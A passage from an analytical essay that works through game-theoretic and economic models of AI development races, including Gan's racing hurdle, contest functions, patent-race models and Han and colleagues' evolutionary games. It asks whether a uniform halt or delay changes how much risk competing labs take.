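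A halt could lower enmity if governments used it to start joint projects or share discoveries, both of which Armstrong and colleagues recommend. Lower enmity never makes teams less careful in either model. A halt could also raise enmity, even without a quarrel, if new evidence convinced both sides that the winner would dominate the loser, because each side would then see a rival's success as worse than before.

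How much reducing enmity helps depends on μ. With two teams that know nothing about capabilities and μ = 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.75 lowers the disaster probability from 0.50 to 0.33, and reducing it to 0.5 removes the risk. At μ = 0.2, where a little skimping on safety can make up for most differences in ability, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 only lowers the disaster probability from 0.9 to 0.8. Moderately better relations during a halt would therefore do little to reduce the risk in such a race.

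### What the teams know

Labs may spend a halt testing their own systems, which would move them from the first column of the table towards the second. If inspectors published their findings, labs would move towards the third. If nobody released a new system during the halt, each lab might instead become less certain about its rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the other parameters: for two teams with *e* = 0.5, it is safer if μ is below about 1.7 and more dangerous above that. With private knowledge, a risky winner is possible only if both teams are weak, which becomes unlikely very quickly as the range of abilities widens. The risk under public knowledge comes from teams being close in ability, which becomes unlikely more slowly.

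Emery-Xu and colleagues ask the same question about two states in a race where luck also matters. In their model, when capabilities are published, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut their precautions sharply. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, *m*.

Their results agree with the precipice model that ignorance of all capabilities is always at least as safe as private knowledge, and that public knowledge can be the most dangerous condition when enmity and decisiveness are both high. The results differ from that model when luck plays a larger part. In an example with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. At *m* = 6, a state with a score 0.3 higher than its rival's wins about 86 percent of the time. The precipice formulas, which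 correspond to unlimited decisiveness, give almost the same risk for public and private knowledge, 0.49.

A tie shows why publicity is less harmful when luck matters more. Two states that know they are equal choose a safety level of 2/*m* at maximum enmity, as calculated earlier. With unlimited decisiveness that level is zero, so discovering a tie is disastrous. When luck matters more, a small cut in safety no longer decides the race. In this model, inspections during a halt would therefore be more likely to reduce the danger if they came while the outcome of the race still depended heavily on luck.

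The paper illustrates these effects with Cold War races. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built up its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as the behaviour of a state that thinks it is behind and cannot check. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik publicly revealed a close race, and the United States prioritised its own delayed satellite project. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

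Both models leave out one reason to prefer openness: competitors may respond to what they see. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also study firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. The longer the lag before deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. A delay that kept finished systems inside the labs for longer would therefore be dangerous in their model, although the secrecy might lower the risk in a race where each team chooses only once.

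### Technological uncertainty

A delay can also change the odds while leaving the gap exactly as it was. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, or pause its development. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

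where Δ is the capability gap and σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is close to zero, the leader almost always wins, and when it is very large the race is close to a coin toss. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formula, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ really measures luck. It is the inverse of decisiveness, and σ = 0.1 is the same as *m* = 10.

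If the gap stays at 0.3 during a delay while σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the leader's chance of winning falls from 95 to 82 percent, the same drop that halving the gap would cause.

To see what the states do about it, we need their payoffs. A state that pauses takes full precautions. A state that races raises its score by 0.15 but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. At *C* = 0, a catastrophe is no worse than losing, which is the precipice model's maximum enmity. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they also allow it to be much worse. If the leader pauses, the follower prefers to pause too when

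*C* ≥ (1/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

With a gap of 0.3, this threshold is 3.9 at σ = 0.1 and 1.9 at σ = 0.2. The table shows the stable outcomes and the resulting probability of catastrophe for two values of *C*, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Gap | σ | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Outcome at *C* = 0 | Outcome at *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 95% | Only the follower races: 3% | Only the follower races: 3% |
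| 0.3 | 0.2 | 82% | Both race: 15% | Both pause: 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% | Both race: 15% | Both pause, or both race: 0% or 15% |

At *C* = 3, the extra uncertainty makes the follower more cautious. When σ is 0.1, racing against a leader that pauses almost quadruples the follower's chance of winning, from 5 to 18 percent. When σ is 0.2, it less than doubles that chance, from 18 to 32 percent, which is not worth the added risk of catastrophe. At *C* = 0, the follower races at both values of σ. The leader pauses when σ is 0.1 because its lead is reliable, but races when σ is 0.2 because luck matters more.

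Roussel and colleagues conclude that moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. This holds for a follower that fears catastrophe much more than defeat, but at *C* = 0 the same uncertainty raises the probability of catastrophe fivefold. Reducing the winner's advantage, which works much like lowering enmity, is more dependable. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the follower's threshold in the first row falls from 3.9 to 2.5, and both states pause at *C* = 3.

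The last row also qualifies the precipice result for gaps. When the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 at *C* = 3, the follower no longer races against a leader that pauses, and a mutual pause becomes stable. A mutual race is also stable, so a smaller gap may lead to either outcome.

A delay would raise σ if new methods appeared in the meantime and made the leader's experience less relevant, and lower it if the teams learned which approach would work. The second case corresponds to the rise in decisiveness during the race for the atomic bomb.

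## How the prize depends on arrival dates

Delaying every lab by twelve months doesn't change the length of a six-month lead, but it may change the lead's value, depending on the contest function, which converts arrival dates into chances of winning. In the small race, each month of lead added the same amount to a lab's chance of winning, so the delay didn't change the lead's value. If six months counted for less at the end of a three-year race than at the end of a one-year race, the same delay would give labs less reason to hurry.

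### A contest in which only head starts count

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models labs racing from 0 to 1 on the same capability index as in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on research into stronger systems. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest, so the only precaution a lab can take is to go more slowly. If lab *i* arrives in month *T*ᵢ, its chance of winning a commercial prize is

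exp(−κ*T*ᵢ) / (the sum of exp(−κ*T*) over all the labs)

This is a logit contest, in which each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a year by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of each of its two rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

Adding *D* months to every arrival date multiplies every term in the formula by exp(−κ*D*). This common factor cancels, so each lab's chance of winning the prize stays the same. This holds for any κ, from zero, where the winner is random regardless of arrival dates, to values so high that the first lab to arrive almost always wins. Gan's value of κ describes a market in which arriving first helps but customers can still switch to a later system.

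### When a lab will accept another month

How fast a lab goes depends on what it gains and loses by arriving a month later. Each lab has a business worth *B*, and the winner also gets a prize worth Π. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and every lab's business.

If all the labs slow their research enough to arrive a month later, the hazard they accumulate on the way falls by an amount *V*. A *V* of 1 percent means that the hazard falls by 0.01. *V* is positive if the safety knowledge gained in the extra month outweighs the added exposure to danger.

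Suppose *N* labs are level and one considers arriving a month later on its own. Its systems account for only 1/*N* of the total hazard, so its delay reduces the total hazard by *V*/*N*. This raises the lab's expected payoff by the same fraction, because the lab is that much more likely to survive to collect it.

The delay has two costs. With a monthly discount rate *r*, waiting reduces the payoff by a fraction *r*. The lab's chance of winning also falls, at a rate of κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*) per month. Multiplying that by Π gives the expected loss of prize money, and dividing by the lab's whole expected payoff, Π/*N* + *B*, turns the loss into a fraction:

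κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*)

Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The lab is indifferent about the extra month when the gain equals the two costs:

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's racing condition:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. A racing lab accepts another month only if that month reduces the hazard by at least that much. For three labs with *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 1/2, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Of this, 0.75 percentage points come from discounting and from each lab counting only a third of its hazard, and the other 7.5 come from the contest.

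If a common rule sets one pace for all the labs, they arrive later together and their chances of winning don't change. Each month of delay then saves the full *V*, and the only loss is from discounting, so the hurdle is *r*, or 0.25 percent.

The racing condition does not include an arrival date, so a uniform delay of any length leaves each lab's pace unchanged if *V* stays the same. Safety knowledge gained during the delay could change *V*, but that effect is separate from the extra time.

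The gap between the two hurdles also explains how labs could welcome a delay that none of them would choose alone. Suppose another month would save 3 percent of hazard. If all three labs slow down, each gains 3 percent and loses 0.25 percent to discounting. A lab that slows down alone gains only 1 percent and loses 2.75 percent. A lab could therefore sincerely welcome a chip shortage that slowed all three, and still race as hard as before once the shortage ended.

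### How much weight the calibration can bear

In Gan's scenario, three racing labs use half their computing power for research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06 percent for research and finish in 69 months, and the probability falls to 6 percent.

Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, calculated *V* at that pace, and then chose κ to make the hurdle of 8.3 percent match. The result shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it is not independent evidence that competition is that strong. The 75 percent is also an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, which is about seven times the hurdle under a common rule rather than 33 times. If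 racing labs could finish in less than about 13 months, no value of κ would fit the assumed research share.

The cancellation doesn't depend on any of these numbers, but the effect of changing κ does. If κ is halved, the labs spend 8 percent on research, take about 29 months and have a 49 percent probability of catastrophe. If κ is doubled, they spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81 percent. A delay could therefore have a large effect if it made head starts matter less, even though the added months themselves have no effect.

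### The number of labs

The hurdle also depends on the number of labs, which a long halt may change. Gan calculates the hurdle for different numbers of labs, keeping κ and the ratio of Π to *B* fixed. The last column in the table uses a different assumption about hazard, and its figures were calculated from Gan's formula.

| Labs | Hurdle, total hazard fixed | Research share | Catastrophe probability | Hurdle, hazard per lab fixed |
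|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |

In the main version, total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. Adding a fourth lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab then carries a quarter of the hazard instead of a third, so it has less reason to slow down. Each also has one more rival to take the prize from.

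A more natural assumption may be that every additional lab brings its own hazard, so a new rival doesn't reduce the danger that each existing lab creates. The rival still adds to the competition, but it also adds another business that a catastrophe would destroy, which makes the prize a smaller part of what is at stake. The hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls slightly. The total risk still rises with each lab from one to five in Gan's calculations, because more systems can go wrong.

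If a halt lasted long enough for a fourth lab to enter, the existing labs might race much harder or very slightly less hard, but the race would be more dangerous either way.

### When the ratio of dates matters instead

The logit formula is a choice, and a different one can make a uniform delay matter. Suppose that a lab's odds depend on the ratio of the two arrival dates, raised to some power *m*:

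A's odds against B = (*T*_B / *T*_A)^*m*

With *m* = 2, a lab that arrives in month 12 has a 69 percent chance of beating one that arrives in month 18. If both arrive twelve months later, in months 24 and 30, the leader's chance falls to 61 percent, because its six-month lead is now a fifth of the follower's arrival time instead of a third.

Economists studied both kinds of formula long before applying them to AI. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared contests whose outcome depends on the ratio of two sides' efforts with contests whose outcome depends on the difference. Under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any. Under the difference form, it keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with full information, and the difference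 form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

A lab that never arrives gets nothing under either form, so that argument doesn't help us choose between them for arrival dates. Their mathematical properties are more useful here. Skaperdas (1996) derived both forms from basic axioms in *Contest success functions*. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged in the ratio form, while adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves them unchanged in the logit form.

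The same distinction holds for arrival dates. A one-off delay adds the same number of months to every date, and a lasting slowdown multiplies every date by the same factor. The next table illustrates the leader's chance of winning under each form, with *m* = 2 for the ratio form and κ = 0.135 for the difference form so that the leader begins with the same chance in both.

| Arrival dates | Difference form | Ratio form |
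|---|---|---|
| Months 12 and 18 | 69% | 69% |
| Months 24 and 30, after a one-off delay of twelve months | 69% | 61% |
| Months 24 and 36, after a slowdown to half speed | 84% | 69% |

Neither form makes both events neutral, so the choice of form settles which kind of delay will matter.

Under the ratio form, a uniform delay also lowers the reward for hurrying. If two rivals would both otherwise arrive in month *T* and *m* = 2, saving a month adds 1/(2*T*) to a lab's chance of winning. That is 2.8 percentage points when *T* is 18 and 1.7 points when *T* is 30, so the twelve-month delay reduces the gain from a saved month by 40 percent.

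We can put this into Gan's racing condition by replacing κ with *m*/*T*. Setting the exponent *m* to 1.35 gives the same 0.075 at 18 months, and therefore the same hurdle of 8.3 percent. After a twelve-month delay, *m*/*T* is 0.045 and the hurdle is 5.3 percent, if *V* is unchanged. Removing one of the three labs would lower the hurdle only slightly more. The hurdle would fall a little further once the labs slowed down in response to the delay, because they would then arrive even later.

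### Which months belong in the ratio

That result depends on the date we start counting from. Arrival "in month 12" means twelve months after that date, and choosing a different one changes the ratio of the two labs' arrival times but not the six-month difference between them. If we started counting five years earlier, the same two labs would arrive in months 72 and 78, and the leader's chance would be only 54 percent.

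How luck enters the race suggests whether to start from the logit form or the ratio form. Jia and colleagues show that the logit form can arise when luck adds to a contestant's effort, and the ratio form when luck multiplies it. For arrival dates, this is roughly the difference between a project that may slip by three months and one that may slip by 20 percent. Large projects plausibly slip in proportion to the work they involve, but a halt adds time without adding work. If two labs have 12 and 18 months of work to do, and luck scales with that work, a twelve-month halt partway through delays both finishes by twelve months and doesn't affect who finishes first.

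The ratio should therefore use months of work, which remain 12 and 18 after a halt. It should use the later calendar dates only if the delay adds random variation in proportion to its length, for example because a new requirement gives every lab another year of uncertain work. Buyers might also care less about a six-month lead after a longer race, but that is a claim about the market and would need its own evidence.

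### Races without memory

The classic economic models of patent races illustrate the same point but treat chance differently. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for research at the start, and its spending determines its constant success rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if nobody has made it yet. The first firm to succeed takes the prize, and a firm's chance of being first is its success rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates.

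Suppose lab A has a success rate of 6 percent a month and lab B has a rate of 4 percent. A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the expected wait for a winner is ten months. If a halt stops both labs for a year, they resume at the same rates, so A still has a 60 percent chance of winning and the expected wait is ten months from the restart.

This is a ratio contest between success rates, not dates, and the two are easy to confuse. Working alone, A would expect to succeed after 16.7 months and B after 25, and applying a ratio formula with an exponent of 1 to those times correctly gives A a 60 percent chance of winning. Adding the twelve-month halt to both times would reduce that figure to 56 percent, even though nothing about the race has changed.

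A constant success rate also makes the race memoryless, so a year of unsuccessful work brings a firm no closer to success than a year of idleness. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues object in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can pull ahead. In their alternative model, a firm's success rate rises with its experience. If there is room for only one profitable firm and the follower cannot overtake the leader, even a tiny head start can make the follower drop out.

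AI development builds on earlier work, so this objection applies to it. But the result for a halt holds even if the race is not memoryless, provided the halt leaves each firm where it was. If both firms stop for a year and keep everything they have learned, the leader has the same head start in experience when they resume.

That condition would fail if firms lost knowledge during the delay. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) models two firms whose success rates depend on both current research and accumulated knowledge, which can decay as staff leave. If knowledge decays by 2 percent a month and two firms start a halt with 100 and 60 units, they have about 79 and 47 a year later, so the leader loses more units than the follower. Both may then spend more on research than before the halt, because a firm in this model tends to spend less as its own knowledge grows.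 But a firm can respond to its rival's knowledge by spending either more or less, so the overall effect depends on the model's parameter values.

Doraszelski rejects memoryless races mainly because real competitors respond to one another's progress. After Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster. A memoryless model therefore probably describes an AI race poorly, but such responses are not evidence that a pure halt would change the labs' relative positions.

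### Payoffs that the delay does not shift equally

In the small race, discounting a delayed prize left the labs' choices unchanged because it shrank every payoff by the same proportion. The same holds in Gan's model, where the prize and the value of each lab's business both pay out at the end, so a year's delay reduces each by 3 percent. A delay can change the labs' choices if it postpones only some payoffs or changes their relative size.

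Gan's payoffs leave out the revenue that AI labs earn from their current systems while they develop the next ones. Profits that a lab earns during a halt and pays out to its owners do not affect its later choices, because the owners keep them whether or not the lab hurries. Profits that build up the business matter more, since a catastrophe would destroy them. If a year of sales doubled *B* while the prize stayed the same, π would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 and the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3 to 5.8 percent. If the prize also doubled, the hurdle would stay at 8.3 percent.

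How a delay affects investment depends on when the labs pay their costs. In Loury's model, the firms pay for all their research at the start. If they know that the prize will come a year late, its value falls but the cost doesn't, so they invest less. If they learn about the delay only after paying, it can't change how much they invest.

In Lee and Wilde's (1980) reformulation of *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays a running cost until one succeeds. If that cost continues through a halt, every firm loses money, but those that stay in the race face the same choice afterwards because they cannot recover what they spent. Some firms may leave instead. In the main version of Gan's model, going from three labs to two would reduce the hurdle to 5.0 percent, a far larger effect than that of discounting.

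The timing of costs also affects how firms respond to additional rivals, which is a reason for caution about Gan's result on the number of labs. In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, because its chance of winning falls but it still pays the full cost. In Lee and Wilde's model, where firms pay running costs until the race ends, each firm spends more. Additional rivals still reduce its chance of winning, but they also shorten the race, so it pays for less time.

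A prize that expires on a fixed date gives firms a reason to speed up after a delay. In Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), the race is memoryless, but the prize is worthless after a known end date, and firms put in more effort as that date approaches. Some of the increase comes from discounting, because the prize keeps the same present value while later research costs less in present terms. Even without discounting, two firms put in 50 percent more effort at the deadline than long before it. This is because a firm that fails early may still win later, so early success is worth less than the full prize, while a firm that fails at the deadline has no later chance. If a halt uses up a year of the remaining time, the firms therefore resume with more effort than when they stopped, unless the end date is also postponed by a year, in which case their effort is unchanged.

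## Races counted in development rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into development rounds, each of which brings in income that Gan's model leaves out. A uniform delay can either lengthen each round, which changes nothing in the model, or add rounds, which makes the final prize matter less relative to the income earned along the way.

### Payoffs in each round

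Two teams each need *W* rounds of careful work to finish. In every round they share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. A safe team pays a cost *c* for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, finishing in *W*/*s* rounds. The first team to finish wins a prize *B*, which is split if they tie. A team that always skips precautions has a probability *p* of a setback in which it loses everything, and the probability is proportionally lower if it skips them only some of the time. In the main version the setback harms only the team that caused it, unlike the disasters in the earlier models, which harm everyone.

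Han and colleagues mostly set *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000. Leaving the prize aside, two safe teams then earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe team 0.6. With the prize spread over the rounds, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | *B*/2*W* + 1 | 0.6 |
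| Always unsafe | (1 − *p*)(1.5*B*/*W* + 2.4) | (1 − *p*)(0.75*B*/*W* + 2) |

The factor of 1.5 on the prize appears because an unsafe team collects it after two-thirds as many rounds.

In a race of 100 rounds with *p* = 0.6, two safe teams each get 51 per round, and two unsafe teams each get 31. If only one team is safe, it gets 0.6 and the unsafe team gets 61. Each team therefore does better by skipping precautions, whatever the other does.

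### Which strategy spreads

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which assumes that competitors copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. In a population of 100 teams that race in pairs, a team is more likely to copy another team's strategy the further that team's payoff exceeds its own. Safe play has the advantage in this process if it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Adding up each row of the table gives the condition:

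*p* > 1 − (*B*/2*W* + 1.6)/(2.25*B*/*W* + 4.4)

The teams as a group are better off if all are safe when

*p* > 1 − (*B*/2*W* + 1)/(0.75*B*/*W* + 2)

If the prize per round, *B*/*W*, is much larger than the benefit *b*, the smaller terms have little effect and the two thresholds are approximately 1 − 1/(3*s*) and 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.78 and 0.33. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safety but unsafe play spreads.

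Another strategy, called conditionally safe, starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. It helps little when the prize is only a few rounds away, because an unsafe rival wins anyway. It does much better in a long race because, although the conditional team still loses the prize, it gives up only a little income in the first round and then earns as much per round as its rival.

The next table gives the thresholds for races of different lengths, calculated from Han and colleagues' formulas.

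| Rounds | Prize per round | All safe is better for the group above | Conditionally safe play spreads above | Always-safe play spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

At *p* = 0.6, unsafe play spreads in a race of 100 rounds, while conditionally safe play spreads in a race of 10,000. In very long races with low risk, the dilemma reverses, and conditionally safe play spreads even though the teams would earn more if all were unsafe. This happens, for example, when *p* is 0.4 and the race has 100,000 rounds. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases, but they measure welfare as the teams' average payoff, which leaves out everyone else.

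The steep fall in the middle threshold also depends on who bears the setback. A conditional team that meets an unsafe rival skips precautions from the second round on, but its payoff carries no risk because it loses the race. In a supplementary version, one team's setback also destroys its rival's payoff, and the threshold for conditional play falls towards 0.5 instead of 0.25 as the race gets longer. This version is closer to the kind of disaster in the precipice model, and it makes a distant prize less reassuring.

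More teams widen the dilemma zone when the prize is near. With *N* teams, safe play spreads only above

1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*

This rises from 0.78 for two teams to 0.94 for five, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. The risk level above which the group prefers safety stays at 0.33.

### Longer rounds and additional rounds

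If a chip shortage made every round take two months instead of one, *W*, *B*, *b*, *c* and *s* would stay the same, and so would the thresholds, because the payoffs don't depend on how long a round lasts. A twelve-month halt between two rounds would also leave them unchanged.

This assumes that a round brings the same benefit however long it lasts, as it would if customers paid for each new release. If labs instead sell subscriptions and pay safety staff every month, doubling the length of a round doubles both its income and the cost of its precautions. For teams that are always safe or always unsafe, this has the same effect as doubling the number of rounds.

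Additional rounds do move the thresholds, provided the prize stays the same size. A compulsory new approval stage could add rounds, as could a discovery that current methods won't work and that everyone must go back several steps. Han and colleagues mention two other causes, the exposure of unsafe behaviour and a loss of public trust in AI, but leave them for later work.

The same percentage increase in length lowers the threshold for conditional safety more in a longer race. Adding 20 rounds to a race of 100 lowers it only from 0.769 to 0.767, while adding 1,000 rounds to a race of 5,000 lowers it from 0.53 to 0.51. At *p* = 0.6, the race of 100 rounds would have to become almost 30 times as long before conditional safety spread. A delay of ordinary length therefore has almost no effect on a race whose prize is near, where unsafe play is most tempting.

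Extra rounds can also make inspections more effective. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching an unsafe team in each round, and a team that is caught loses that round's benefit, inspections lower the threshold for always-safe play by less than 0.01 in the race of 100 rounds, because the prize is much larger than the lost income. In an extremely long race, the same inspections give safe play the advantage even with no risk of a setback.

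A temporary loss of rounds differs from a lasting change in the length of the race. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes a version in which each round is followed by another with a fixed probability ω, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − ω). At ω = 0.99, teams expect 100 more rounds, however many they have completed. If an outside event sets every team back 20 rounds, they expect 120 until they have made up the loss, and then 100 again. If the event instead raises ω to 0.995, they expect 200 for as long as ω stays at that level.

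In both versions, a team follows one strategy for a whole race, and strategies spread as teams copy one another. The thresholds therefore describe which strategies a population settles on when all its races have a given length. They are a weaker guide to what two labs would do if an outside event lengthened the race they were already in.

The risk of a setback also doesn't build up with the number of rounds. A team that is always unsafe faces the same *p* over 100 rounds as over 120. If each unsafe round instead carried its own risk of half a percent, the team's total risk would rise from 39 to 45 percent, even if nobody changed strategy.

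### Competitors with unequal connections

In the basic model, every team is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place the teams on networks where a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. With 100 rounds, unsafe play becomes less common across most combinations of speed and risk, and the most connected teams are the most inclined to be safe. On a regular grid, where all teams have the same number of neighbours, the results barely differ from the basic model's.

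The benefit seems to come from the large total payoffs of well-connected firms, which lead other firms to copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each firm's payoff by its number of rivals, the benefit almost disappears.

In races of a million rounds, the most connected firms prefer unsafe play, whether or not it is good for the group. But making the single most connected firm permanently safe, as an example to the others, was enough in most simulations to make the whole population safe. A delay long enough to move a race from the near-prize to the distant-prize case could therefore change which firms take the most risks.

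These firms differ only in how many rivals they have. They share the same speed and starting point, so the extension cannot show whether a common delay favours leaders or followers. Other models show this through capability gaps.

### The experiment with human players

The laboratory race that Fernández Domingos and Han reported in July 2026 is a short version of this model. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The players acted as competing companies and received the same round payoffs as above: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and 2.4 and 0.6 if they differed. The player who had advanced further at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

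From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. A winning or tied player who had a setback lost everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who was unsafe in six of nine rounds therefore faced a 40 percent risk.

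From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in each of the other two groups. The rival's previous move predicted these choices, but a test of each player's appetite for financial risk did not. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reproduced the original regression almost exactly, then fitted a different kind of model to the same data. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of that model's predictive weight and the player's own last move for 6 percent.

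The evidence on falling behind is less clear than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, each step behind raised a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another.

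Players' positions also depended partly on their earlier choices, since unsafe moves advance a player faster. Pham and colleagues raise this problem about their own races between language models, in which frequent risk-takers tend to end up in the lead. The same pattern among human players could hide part of any effect of falling behind. Assigning head starts at random would avoid this problem.

### The thresholds in a longer race

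Fernández Domingos and Han also work out when each kind of play is an equilibrium. If each player must play either always safe or always unsafe, two safe players expect 50 + 9 = 59 each. A player who switches to unsafe play expects 121.6 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is now the maximum risk, so both playing safe is an equilibrium if *p* is at least 0.515. Two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, and one who switches to safe play expects 5.4, so both playing unsafe is an equilibrium if *p* is at most 0.921. Both equilibria exist when *p* is from 0.515 to 0.921.

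The paper gives these two thresholds only for nine rounds. The table extends them to longer races, with the prize still at 100, using new calculations from the paper's payoffs. For a race of *L* expected rounds, the thresholds are 1 − (50 + *L*)/(100 + 2.4*L*) and 1 − 0.6*L*/(50 + 2*L*). The last column is also a new calculation, in which an unsafe player can switch to conditional safety as well.

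| Expected rounds | Both safe is an equilibrium from | Both unsafe is an equilibrium up to | Both unsafe, if conditional play is possible, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.515 | 0.921 | 0.756 |
| 14 | 0.521 | 0.892 | 0.659 |
| 18 | 0.525 | 0.874 | 0.598 |
| 90 | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.223 |

The extra rounds make both equilibria harder to sustain. A safe player facing an unsafe one wins no prize but still earns 0.6 a round, so a player loses relatively less by giving up the race when there are more rounds. Mutual safety is slightly harder to sustain because safe players each get half of what a lone unsafe player would get from the prize, but only 42 percent of what that player would get from each round.

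With a maximum risk of 90 percent, mutual unsafe play stops being an equilibrium once the race is expected to last 12.5 rounds, even without conditional strategies. Lowering the race's chance of ending from 20 to 10 percent would be enough, since it raises the expected length to 14 rounds.

Conditional play makes the effect larger. After one safe round, a conditional player stays half a step behind an unsafe rival, earns nearly the same income and never faces the setback. In a race of 18 rounds with a maximum risk of 60 percent, this position is worth more than an even chance at the prize. This does little for safety, though, because the conditional player skips precautions from the second round on and the winner skips them in every round.

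Fernández Domingos and Han find that when conditional strategies are available, always-safe play by both players is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they tested. A player can be unsafe once, copy its rival's safe moves from then on, and win by half a step with very little risk.

Real players do not follow the thresholds closely. Pham and colleagues report that the evolutionary model accompanying the experiment, at its main setting, predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels. The players' rates were 64, 56 and 56 percent. The model fits better when payoffs only weakly influence what players copy, in which case a small shift in a threshold would change behaviour very little.

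### What the experiment can show about a common delay

The experiment did not test a common delay. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk, and every pair had the same rule for ending the race. Some races lasted longer than others, but players learned a race's length only when it ended, so they could not adapt to a longer one in advance.

Its findings concern which of two players is ahead and what the rival just did. If both players lost two steps, neither would change, and the result of the race would stay the same because the game ends by chance, not at a finish line. In the original model, teams must complete a fixed amount of work, so the same loss would add rounds for both.

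A common delay could still matter if it led one player to make an unsafe move, because the regression suggests that the other would then be more likely to follow. The experiment gives no reason to expect that first move. Testing whether a delay would prompt it would require telling some pairs to expect nine rounds and others 18, with the same prize, and giving a third group nine rounds with a long wait in the middle. The model predicts that the wait would make no difference.

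## Uniform cuts in computing resources

A chip shortage delays developers by reducing their compute. Development continues, and each lab must decide how to divide its smaller supply between getting ahead and safety. A fixed-length halt doesn't require that decision, so we can't infer the effects of a shortage from the cancellation results for halts.

### A budget split between speed and safety

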